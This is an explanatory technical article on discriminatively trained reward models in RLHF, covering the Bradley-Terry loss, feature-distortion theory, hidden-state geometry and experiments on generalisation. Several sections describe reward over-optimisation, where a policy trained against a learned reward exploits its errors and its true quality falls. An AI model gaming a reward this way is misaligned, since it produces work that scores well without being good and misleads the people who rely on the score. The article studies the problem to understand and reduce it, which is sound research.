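# Over-optimisation and loss of language ability in discriminatively trained reward models

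## Reward models, preference losses and two meanings of over-optimisation

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots towards goals that are hard to write as rules, such as helpfulness or a pleasant tone. Lambert (2025) describes the basic steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements about which of several answers is better, and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model, which stands in for the human judges because they could not grade every answer that a training run produces.

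Most reward models are language models retrained to score text. Since 2024, several research groups have argued that this retraining damages what the original model had learned about language, that the damage makes the scores unreliable on unfamiliar text, and that a chatbot trained on those scores learns to exploit the errors. They propose continuing some ordinary language-model training alongside the reward training. Their argument depends on how developers build a reward model and on which loss they train it with (a loss is the quantity that training reduces).

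### From language model to reward model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates which token comes next. Most of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are in a stack of transformer layers called the backbone. For each token in the text, the backbone computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in the widely used open model Llama-3.1-8B. Because the model processes text from left to right, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Another layer, the language-model head (LM head), turns a hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The backbone and the LM head are trained together on an enormous amount of text, and the hidden states come to encode information that helps predict the next token, such as grammar, facts, register and the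 course of an argument.

To make a reward model, developers take off the LM head and put a reward head in its place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this as the typical construction, for models from about 350 million parameters up to 70 billion. The reward head is usually a single linear layer:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token, and w is a vector of weights with the same length as the hidden state. The last token is used because only its hidden state depends on the whole answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the new head adds 4,096 weights to a backbone with billions.

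Those few thousand weights start out random. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method: each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of entries in the hidden state. The vector w then has a length of about 1 and points in a random direction. The first scores are therefore noise, even though the hidden states already encode a great deal about the text. Training normally adjusts the head and the backbone together.

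### The Bradley-Terry loss

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt, an answer that the judge preferred and an answer that the judge rejected. Nobody supplies a target score. To get scores out of comparisons, most developers use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i, and sets the probability that a judge picks i over j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert works through what happens if one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r. The probability becomes

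P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(Δ), with Δ = r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)

where Δ is the reward gap and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

Training minimises the average of this over all pairs. A few values show its shape.

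| Reward gap Δ | Probability σ(Δ) | Loss | Update factor 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At a gap of 0, the model gives each response an equal chance of being preferred, and the loss is log 2. The update factor scales how much a pair changes the parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* likens this to mining for hard examples, with the largest gradients on pairs whose scores are close together, though the update factor is even larger for pairs in the wrong order.

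The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101 and 99 give the same loss as scores of 1 and −1. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to shift each reward model's scores so that the untrained chatbot's answers averaged zero before comparing the models.

The loss also never reaches zero. A pair with a score gap of 2 is already in the right order, but widening the gap to 5 still cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.007. If most pairs are already in order, multiplying every score by the same factor above 1 can lower the average loss without changing any ranking. Developers do little to stop this. According to Lambert, the most common precaution against overfitting is to go through the data only once, and most reward models have no regularisation (an extra term to restrain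 the fit) beyond the comparison loss.

The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for producing text, and this omission matters most for the dispute. If an update makes the hidden states worse for predicting the next token but slightly better for telling the two answers apart, the loss goes down and training keeps the update.

### Discriminative and generative reward models

Researchers call this kind of model discriminative because it is trained to separate better answers from worse ones by score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, contrast it with the generative reward model, which keeps the LM head and uses tokens to judge. In one common set-up, which Lambert illustrates with a prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the generative model receives a question and two answers, writes a short comparison, and ends with a verdict of A, B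 or a tie. In another, developers read off the probability that the model gives to a token such as "yes". Both kinds of model can therefore produce a single number, and the difference between them is whether the judgement passes through the LM head.

The claim that reward models lose language ability concerns discriminative models, whose standard training has no loss for producing text. A model that outputs a scalar score can still be trained with such a loss. Lambert recalls that the 2021 verifiers for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, had a small scoring head and were also trained on the next-token loss. Those verifiers learned from correct and incorrect solutions instead of preference pairs, and the joint training did not become the default.

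### How a chatbot comes to depend on the score

In this literature the language model under optimisation is the policy. There are two standard ways to optimise it against a reward model.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change. Raising n increases the score's influence on the output. It also makes it more likely that the reward model will overrate a bad answer, and the system returns that answer if its score is the highest.

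Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, changes the policy itself. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. PPO then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers that scored better than expected more likely, while limiting how far each update can change the policy. The updated policy answers the next batch. Over many rounds, the policy can move far from its starting point and produce kinds of text that were rare or absent in the preference data.

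The usual brake is a KL penalty, which Lambert describes as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is an average over answers that the policy writes: the log-probability of the answer under the policy, minus its log-probability under a fixed reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

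reward − η × KL

with η setting the strength of the brake. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model enters the average at log 10, or about 2.3. The penalty holds the policy near familiar text, where the scores deserve more trust.

Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, even though it changes no parameters, because picking the top answer changes the output distribution. Gao and colleagues compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so it grows very slowly with the number of samples. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

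### Two meanings of over-optimisation

Most of the literature uses "over-optimisation" for something that happens to a policy. Gao and colleagues connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Checking for it with human graders would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, a tenth of which they held back for testing. They trained smaller reward models on the labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against these proxies while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The reward model is frozen throughout each run, so it is the policy or, with best-of-n, the selection of answers that is over-optimised.

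Hong and colleagues also use "over-optimisation" for a problem that can arise in the reward model's own training, before any policy is involved. They define it using four test sets. The in-domain set has the same prompts as the training data and answers from the same language models. The other three have new prompts, answers from language models that contributed nothing to the training data, or both. They call a reward model over-optimised when its accuracy rises on the training and in-domain data but its performance on the other three sets stalls or gets worse. This differs somewhat from textbook overfitting, in which performance suffers even on new data from the same source. A developer who tested only on in-domain data could therefore miss over-optimisation.

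They credit the idea to Gao and colleagues, whom they read as describing a reward model that fails to generalise because of excessive training. That reading is a stretch, because the main experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* vary how hard one optimises against a finished reward model. In a side test, Gao and colleagues trained reward models for four passes over the data instead of one, and the gold score did not change, whereas four times as much data helped substantially. A single side test is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that training a reward model for longer makes it easier to exploit.

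*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), which cites both of these papers, uses "over-optimisation" in a slightly different sense, to mean a failure in which a Bradley-Terry model's preference probabilities converge to 1. This convergence reflects the model's confidence and is not in itself evidence of bad ranking. For example, multiplying every score by ten moves the probabilities for correctly ordered pairs towards 1 but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same answer. PPO would behave differently, because the inflated rewards would outweigh a KL penalty of fixed strength.

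It is therefore safest to use two full names, "over-optimisation of the policy" and "over-optimisation in reward-model training". Either can occur without the other. A reward model that ranks unfamiliar text badly may do little harm if the policy barely changes, for example with best-of-4 sampling on ordinary prompts. Conversely, a reward model that shows no decline on any test set still has errors, and a policy optimised hard enough against it may exploit them. Lambert calls over-optimisation of the policy unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned approximation.

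### The claim in three links

The argument about language ability joins the two phenomena in a single chain:

1. Training on preferences alone erodes the language ability of the backbone.
2. That erosion makes the reward model worse at ranking text unlike its training data.
3. The poor ranking lets a policy exploit the score.

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training small reward models with the help of a larger language model. "Solely optimizing for discriminative signals can lead to reward over-optimization", they write, by which they mean a gradual loss of the model's "foundational understanding of language", which they consider essential for generalisation. For this account, they cite *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRM, a reward model that keeps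 its LM head and trains it on text alongside the reward head.

The citation does not match the sentence exactly. Yang and colleagues write that a randomly initialised reward head can distort pretrained features, the useful structure in the hidden states, and so worsen performance on unfamiliar data. They use "over-optimisation" for the eventual result, a fall in the policy's true quality. Zhou and colleagues apply the term to the reward model itself, and they describe the distorted features as a lost understanding of language, which is a stronger claim. Pan and colleagues list much the same problem among the weaknesses of discriminative reward models, in wording closer to Yang and colleagues'. All three papers rely, directly or through one another, on the same earlier theory of fine-tuning, so their agreement adds little beyond that theory and the results of their own experiments.

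A finished discriminative reward model cannot generate text because its LM head has been removed, so the substantive question about its language ability is whether its hidden states still support text prediction. One test is to reattach the original LM head to the retrained backbone and measure whether it predicts text as well as before. If it does worse, the information may be gone, or it may remain in a rearranged form that a newly trained head could read. Some of the lost information may not matter, since a model that only assigns scores has little use for knowing which of two synonyms is more likely to come next.

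Reward models may rank new text badly for other reasons. Hong and colleagues blame a growing spread in the lengths of the hidden-state vectors, an explanation that does not involve language. Zhou and colleagues themselves point to preference pairs whose two answers differ in length, formatting or style, because a reward model can learn to favour those features instead of quality. If adding a text-generation loss improves the ranking of unfamiliar answers, it might have done so by protecting language ability, as the argument holds, by restraining the hidden states in some more general way, or by supplying extra training on good answers. Neither a better benchmark score nor a better policy is enough to distinguish between these explanations. A policy can exploit even a fairly good reward model if the optimisation runs long enough, so a fair test of whether poor ranking leads to exploitation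 has to apply the same optimisation pressure to different reward models and judge the resulting answers by a standard that comes from none of them.

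## Theory: why a preference-only loss can distort the language model underneath

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the backbone only through the two scores. Deriving how the loss changes the hidden states shows why next-token prediction might suffer, though the argument leaves much unresolved.

### The gradient on the two hidden states

Write h_p for the hidden state at the last token of the preferred answer and h_r for the one at the last token of the rejected answer. The reward head applies the same weight vector w to both, so the reward gap is

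Δ = w · (h_p − h_r)

The loss, −log σ(Δ), changes with the gap at a rate of −(1 − σ(Δ)). The gap in turn changes with h_p at a rate of w, and with h_r at a rate of −w. By the chain rule:

∂loss/∂h_p = −(1 − σ(Δ)) w

∂loss/∂h_r = +(1 − σ(Δ)) w

Because gradient descent steps against the gradient, it pushes the preferred answer's hidden state in the direction of w and the rejected answer's hidden state equally hard in the opposite direction, as Hong and colleagues also derive. These directions are the same whatever the answers are about.

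The LM head appears in neither equation, so nothing in the gradient opposes a change that makes next-token prediction worse.

Hidden states are not themselves parameters, though. Training adjusts the backbone's weights, which every text shares. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, write out the gradient for those weights. If J_p and J_r are the matrices that describe how h_p and h_r respond to small changes in the backbone, the gradient is

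−(1 − σ(Δ)) (J_p − J_r)ᵀ w

A step of size η then changes the hidden state of any other text, with its own matrix J, by roughly η (1 − σ(Δ)) J (J_p − J_r)ᵀ w, which need not point along w. Language ability is at risk only because of this spillover, because the reward head uses the hidden state at the last token, while next-token prediction uses those at all the earlier positions. The last token is usually an end-of-answer marker, after which a language model has little left to predict.

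The size of the update also depends on how differently the backbone already represents the two answers. For the reward head, the gradient's length is exactly (1 − σ(Δ)) times the distance between h_p and h_r. For the backbone, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound proportional to the same product, assuming J varies smoothly with the hidden state. A correct program and a copy with one logical error have similar hidden states, so their contributions nearly cancel. A refusal paired with a harmful answer can produce a much larger update at the same reward gap. The pairs that change the backbone most may therefore be ones whose answers were already easy to distinguish by their hidden states.

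### A two-token example

In a language model with a two-token vocabulary and a hidden state with two entries, the LM head has one row of weights per token, say (2, 0) and (0, 2). A hidden state of (1, 0) gives the tokens raw scores, or logits, of 2 and 0. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so the first token gets a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.

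Let the reward vector be (0, 1), and suppose training can move hidden states freely. A preferred and a rejected answer both start at (1, 0), and each moves one unit in its own direction. The last column below gives the average next-token loss if the first token actually comes next 88% of the time.

| Hidden state | Reward | Probability of first token | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), both answers at the start | 0 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
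| (1, 1), preferred answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (1, −1), rejected answer | −1 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The reward gap has grown from 0 to 2, and the Bradley-Terry loss, the only measure that training uses, has dropped from 0.693 to 0.127. But next-token prediction has become worse at both hidden states, too uncertain at one and too confident at the other.

The damage depends on the angle between the reward vector w and the differences between the LM head's rows. If u_a and u_b are the rows for two tokens, adding sw to a hidden state changes the difference between their logits by s (u_a − u_b) · w. Softmax depends only on these logit differences, so there is no damage when w is orthogonal to u_a − u_b. In this example u_a − u_b is (2, −2), so a reward vector of (1, 1) would be harmless. Adding it to the hidden state (1, 0) gives (2, 1), which raises the reward from 1 to 3. The logits become 4 and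 2, and the first token's probability stays at 0.88.

A real vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has entries, so normally no reward vector is orthogonal to every difference between rows. But a random reward vector is usually nearly orthogonal to any given difference. A random unit vector with 4,096 entries typically has a dot product of about 1/64 with any fixed unit vector, compared with 0.71 between the reward vector and the normalised row difference in the example. One unit of movement along a newly initialised reward head would therefore disturb a given comparison between tokens about 45 times less, relative to the length of the row difference. Serious damage would require either much larger movements or movements in directions that the LM head uses. Large movements are plausible, since Hong and colleagues observed the distance between the two hidden states growing throughout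 training.

### The feature-distortion theorem

The theory that GRM and its successors cite is older and more general. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compare two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only a new output layer, while full fine-tuning trains everything at once. Their theorem concerns a two-layer linear network:

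f(x) = v · Bx

The matrix B turns an input x with d entries into k features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction. Typical sizes would be d = 10,000 and k = 100, with training data that span about 5,000 of the 10,000 input directions. The true answers are y = v\* · B\*x. Pretraining has supplied a B close to B\*, but v starts at random or at zero, and training minimises the squared error.

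Suppose the network's prediction on a training input x is too high by e. A small gradient step of size η then changes the features of any other input u by

−2ηe (x · u) v

As in the reward model, the change is along the head's weight vector and grows with the prediction error. The extra factor x · u measures how much the two inputs overlap. This factor is zero for an input orthogonal to all the training data, so that input's features keep their pretrained values. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion".

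In a small example, the input has two entries and the network has one feature, with B = (1, 1). The true output is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the correct head is v = 2. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. Linear probing finds v = 2 and predicts correctly for every input, even (0, 1), which is unlike anything in training.

Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both v and the first entry of B, b₁. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, and fitting the training data requires v × b₁ = 2. Training therefore ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, with the second entry of B still at 1. The model then fits the training data but predicts 1.25 instead of 2 for (0, 1). Stopping early would not help, because this prediction equals v, which only rises from 0 to 1.25 during training.

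The general theorem gives a floor under the error on out-of-distribution data. At every moment of fine-tuning, the square root of that error is at least

√σ_min × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ_min is positive if the test data vary in every direction, and cos θ measures how far the pretrained features extend into directions that the training data miss. The vector w\* is the true weight vector from input to answer, and ε bounds the error in the pretrained features. The effect of the starting head v₀ is captured by φ, defined by φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|, which is zero for a correct head and usually large for a random one.

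In the proof, features outside the span of the training data never change, so predictions there are right only if the head gets close to v\*. But moving the head that far also changes the features inside the span, which makes predictions there wrong.

The remedy is to fit the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network. In the small example, v would start at 2, where the error is already zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect pretrained features, this method keeps the out-of-distribution error at zero throughout fine-tuning, whereas starting from a random head keeps it above zero.

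"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" tested image classifiers on ten test sets that differed from the training data. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% out-of-distribution, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole model beat both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. Using the out-of-distribution data to choose when to stop full fine-tuning raised its out-of-distribution accuracy only to 61.3%.

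Their measurements of the features fit the theory less well. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. In-distribution features moved more, as the theory predicts, but out-of-distribution features moved almost 90% as far. Head-first training cut both figures to about 0.001, so part of its benefit may come from changing the network less.

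### What carries over to reward models

Reward models also start with a random head and train the head and backbone together, but they are not linear networks, which makes the analysis harder to apply to them. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the analysis to transformer classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a loss of the same family as Bradley-Terry. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network as linear in its weights near the start of training.

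In their formula, training on one example changes another text's features by the product of the prediction error, the head's weights, and a kernel that measures how much the two texts depend on the same backbone weights. For a linear network, the kernel reduces to the overlap between inputs, which gives Kumar and colleagues' result that inputs orthogonal to the training data keep their features. In a transformer, all texts pass through largely the same weights, so there is no reason to expect the kernel to be exactly zero for any of them. Without directions that training leaves unchanged, the theorem's proof does not apply.

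In Tomihari and Sato's analysis, feature changes grow in proportion to the length of the head and the resulting score changes grow with its square, so with a longer head, the features need to change less to produce the same change in score. They checked this on RoBERTa, a small transformer, using RTE, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Fitting the head alone increased its length from 0.78 to 31, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78 and changed the features instead. Reward models resemble the second case, since Hong and colleagues found that the reward vector keeps its initial length of about 1. Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that their approximation covers only a single pass of gradient descent near the starting point.

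The theorem also assumes that a linear head on the pretrained features could get nearly everything right. That is doubtful for human preferences, because a reward model with a frozen backbone scored lowest in Yang and colleagues' comparison. When ε is large, the theorem's lower bound can fall below zero, and it then rules nothing out. Kumar and colleagues found that the ranking reversed with a weaker pretrained model, where fine-tuning beat linear probing on unfamiliar animal images by 71% to 66%.

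The test data must also be far from the training data. On CIFAR-10.1, whose images were collected in nearly the same way as the training set, fine-tuning scored higher, 92.3% to 82.7%. Preference datasets can cover many topics and styles, so an ordinary new prompt may also be close to the training data. Answers from a policy late in reinforcement learning are more likely to be far from it.

In Kumar and colleagues' model, the features outside the training data are fully preserved, and predictions there fail because the head has adapted to features that changed elsewhere. So even where the theorem applies, it describes something close to the opposite of the lost "understanding of language" that Zhou and colleagues refer to. A text-generation loss might still help by limiting how far the features move on the training texts, so that one head can work with both the old and the new features. The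 benefit would then come from keeping the features consistent, and another way of limiting their movement might work as well.

### A loss with no finite minimum

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses widens, so on some datasets training has no natural stopping point. With squared error, training stops once the predictions match their targets.

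The pairs are separable if some vector w has a positive dot product with the difference h_p − h_r for every pair, which means that w ranks every pair correctly. Doubling such a w lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite w can be the minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent with a suitably small step sends the loss to zero and both the length of w and every gap to infinity. The length grows slowly, roughly in proportion to log t after t steps, because the gradient at a large gap Δ is about e^(−Δ), so each further unit of gap takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

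If the hidden states are fixed, this growth need not harm the ranking, because the ranking depends only on the direction of w. That direction converges to the one that separates the pairs by the widest margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes late training as growth in the norm with a slow rotation towards that direction. Soudry and colleagues argue that this can explain why further training helps even while the validation loss is rising.

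The picture changes when the backbone is trained too, because the gap is a product:

Δ = ‖w‖ × ‖h_p − h_r‖ × cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between w and the difference of the hidden states. Hong and colleagues explain why ‖w‖ hardly changes. The gradient on the reward head is (1 − σ(Δ)) times the distance between the hidden states, and that distance is small early in training, while 1 − σ(Δ) is small later on. The gap therefore has to grow through the hidden states. In the two-token example, moving the preferred answer on from (1, 1) to (1, 3) cuts the first token's probability from 0.50 to 0.02, and the Bradley-Terry loss is still falling.

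In practice, training usually makes a single pass over the data, which limits how far the reward gap Δ grows. Disagreement between judges also limits it. The loss on a pair with a single label has no finite optimum, but if three out of four judges prefer the same answer, the loss on that pair is lowest at σ(Δ) = 0.75, a gap of about 1.1.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single label can distort the fitted rewards in a problem with three possible answers, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first answer with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The fitted gap between the first two rewards is close to the true gap, but the gap between the first and third is infinite. With probability 0.27 that infinite gap has the wrong sign, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward then chooses the third answer,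 whose true reward is 0. With unlimited data from a fixed mix of comparisons, the fitted rewards would converge to the true ones.

This model is a table of three numbers, so it has no hidden states or language ability to lose, yet it still produces a badly fitted reward and an over-optimised policy. An unbounded gap is therefore an alternative explanation for the failures that researchers attribute to lost language ability. It also suggests other remedies, such as the KL term in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, which gives the loss a finite optimum without any text generation. A text-generation loss does not guarantee a finite optimum, because the reward vector can still grow, and so can any difference between hidden states that does not change the token probabilities.

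### Whether a scorer needs language ability

A model that only assigns scores could lose some language ability harmlessly. If its backbone stopped encoding whether a text uses British or American spelling, the next-token loss would rise, but the ranking would be about as good as before.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can recognise correct answers that it can't write. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. An implicit reward model, whose scores come from a language model's own log-probabilities, picked out the valid routes on new graphs with 99.3% accuracy but could not generate any. So a reward model probably doesn't need to be able to write good answers to recognise them. But this doesn't show that a model could still judge prose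 after losing its grasp of grammar or meaning.

Razin and colleagues' analysis of reward heads gives a reason to care about the hidden states all the same. If the backbone is frozen, one training step on a pair changes the score of an unseen answer with hidden state h by

η (1 − σ(Δ)) h · (h_p − h_r)

The reward head can apply what it learns from one answer to another only through the geometry of the hidden states. If two paraphrases have similar hidden states, what the head learns about one carries over to the other, even when they share no words. If preference training scrambled this geometry, the head could no longer generalise.

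In one small test, a preference-only loss did not distort the language model in this way. Razin and colleagues trained whole models, including their backbones, to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. The models with reward heads then ranked paraphrases of those answers perfectly, although no text-generation loss had protected their hidden states. But agreement is easy to tell from disagreement, and similar models trained on general chat data lost accuracy when the test answers were paraphrased or translated.

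The dispute is therefore about which features training damages. The gradient derivation gives no reason to expect training to target unused features for removal, since directions orthogonal to w receive no direct gradient and change only through the shared weights. This side effect matters if it damages a feature that would have separated good answers from bad ones on new text. Suppose that the preference pairs are casual conversations in which the better answer is friendlier and better organised. A feature that tracks whether each step of a proof follows from the last does little to rank those pairs, so damage to it would not show up on an in-distribution test, but the reward model would become worse at spotting false proofs. A rise in next-token loss might not show whether training had damaged that feature or the one for spelling.

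## Measurements inside reward models during training

Researchers studying whether preference-only training harms reward models in practice have mostly measured both the models' performance on held-out pairs as training continues and the geometry of their hidden states. Neither measurement directly shows how well the backbone still predicts text.

### Training for more than one epoch

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a single epoch, or one full pass through the training data. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but with more epochs the model quickly overfitted and its loss on held-out pairs became clearly worse.

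Zhu and colleagues saw much the same in smaller models. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of chatbot answers and trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, test loss started to rise after one or two epochs.

However, the loss can rise without the ranking getting worse. Suppose a reward model orders 75 of 100 test pairs correctly and 25 wrongly, with scores that differ by 1 in every pair. Its average loss is 0.56. If further training triples every difference, the same 75 pairs are still ordered correctly, but the loss rises to 0.80 because the other 25 are now wrong by a larger margin.

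Accuracy seems to deteriorate less than loss when reward models are trained for additional epochs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how strongly RLHF rewards length, includes some reward models trained for five epochs. Their accuracy on held-out pairs usually stopped rising after one or two epochs but did not fall significantly afterwards.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale for *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. They trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models for one, two or three epochs, with several learning rates, backbones and datasets. They then selected the highest-scoring model for each of 18 combinations of backbone and data, and eight of these models had trained for two epochs. Picking the best of several runs favours settings that only sometimes work, so a second epoch may not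 help on average, but it need not hurt, even on unseen prompts. If preference training steadily damaged something that ranking depends on, the second epoch would probably do more harm than this, unless most of the damage had already happened in the first.

Zhu and colleagues explain the success of short training without referring to hidden states. If all rewards start equal, the first gradient step moves each answer's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In their problem with three answers, the first answer wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second, for a net score of about 462. The third answer appears in only one comparison, so its net score is 1 or −1. Even if the third answer wins that comparison by luck, the first is still far ahead after one step. The lucky win can outweigh all the other comparisons only if training continues.

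Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. Each pair starts with a label of 1, meaning that the preferred answer is certainly better. After each epoch, the label becomes

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(Δ)

where Δ is the current reward gap and β was 0.7 in the language-model experiments. If the gap on a pair is still 0 after the first epoch, its label drops to 0.65, and the loss on that pair is then lowest at a gap of about 0.6. If the gap has reached 3, the label only drops to 0.97, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.4. Pairs that the model has barely learned therefore pull on it less in later epochs.

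With this method, the test loss kept falling until training converged. But Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to return, at the end of each epoch, to the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data, and that alone makes a rising test loss less likely. Their analysis of a single pair also shows that the procedure drives the label to 0.5 and the gap to 0 if it runs forever, so it still needs early stopping.

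### The lengths of the hidden states

Hong and colleagues looked for the cause of poor generalisation in the hidden states themselves. Because the score is a dot product, they could split it into three factors:

r(x, y) = ‖w‖ × ‖h(x, y)‖ × cos α

Here ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the norms (lengths) of the reward vector and the hidden state, and α is the angle between them. They hypothesised that preference training makes the norms of the hidden states vary too widely, which leads to extreme scores and poor ranking of new text. As evidence, they noted that as the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers moved apart, the distances between them also became more spread out, with a lengthening tail of pairs very far apart.

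However, two hidden states can move apart without differing in length. If both have a length of 91 and the angle between them is 25 degrees, they are about 40 units apart. The lengths that Hong and colleagues plot range only from about 91 to 93 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from about 174 to 186 for a Qwen model of the same size, probably because both kinds of backbone rescale the hidden state in their last step. If those ranges are typical of individual answers, differences in length change a score by only about 2% in the Llama model and 7% in the Qwen model. Whether a score is positive or negative depends entirely on the angle between the hidden state and the reward head's weight vector.

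To test the hypothesis, Hong and colleagues took 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt from a pool of 17 language models. They used preferences from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, instead of human preferences. They trained on two answers to each prompt and used the other two for the in-domain test. The other three test sets used held-out prompts, answers from four language models outside the pool, or both.

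They compared the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with a version that adds a penalty, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR):

penalty = λ × [ (1 / 2B) × Σ (r_p + r_r) ]²

B is the number of pairs in the training batch, the sum runs over those pairs, and r_p and r_r are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The expression in square brackets is therefore the average score in the batch. In the main comparison, λ was 0.001.

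For the test sets with four answers per prompt, they report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.6 means 80% of pairs are in the right order. The table gives all their results as percentages of correctly ordered pairs, first for the ordinary loss and then with the penalty.

| Backbone | In-domain | New prompts | New answer models | Both new |
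|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 75.6 → 76.2 | 75.3 → 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 80.5 |

New prompts barely changed accuracy, while answers from new models lowered it by about four to six percentage points. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the reward models. The original pool ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, whereas the four new models were all fairly small, so their answers may have been closer in quality and harder to rank. The figures also come from finished reward models, so they do not show whether accuracy on unfamiliar answers stalled or fell during training, which Hong and colleagues' definition of over-optimisation requires.

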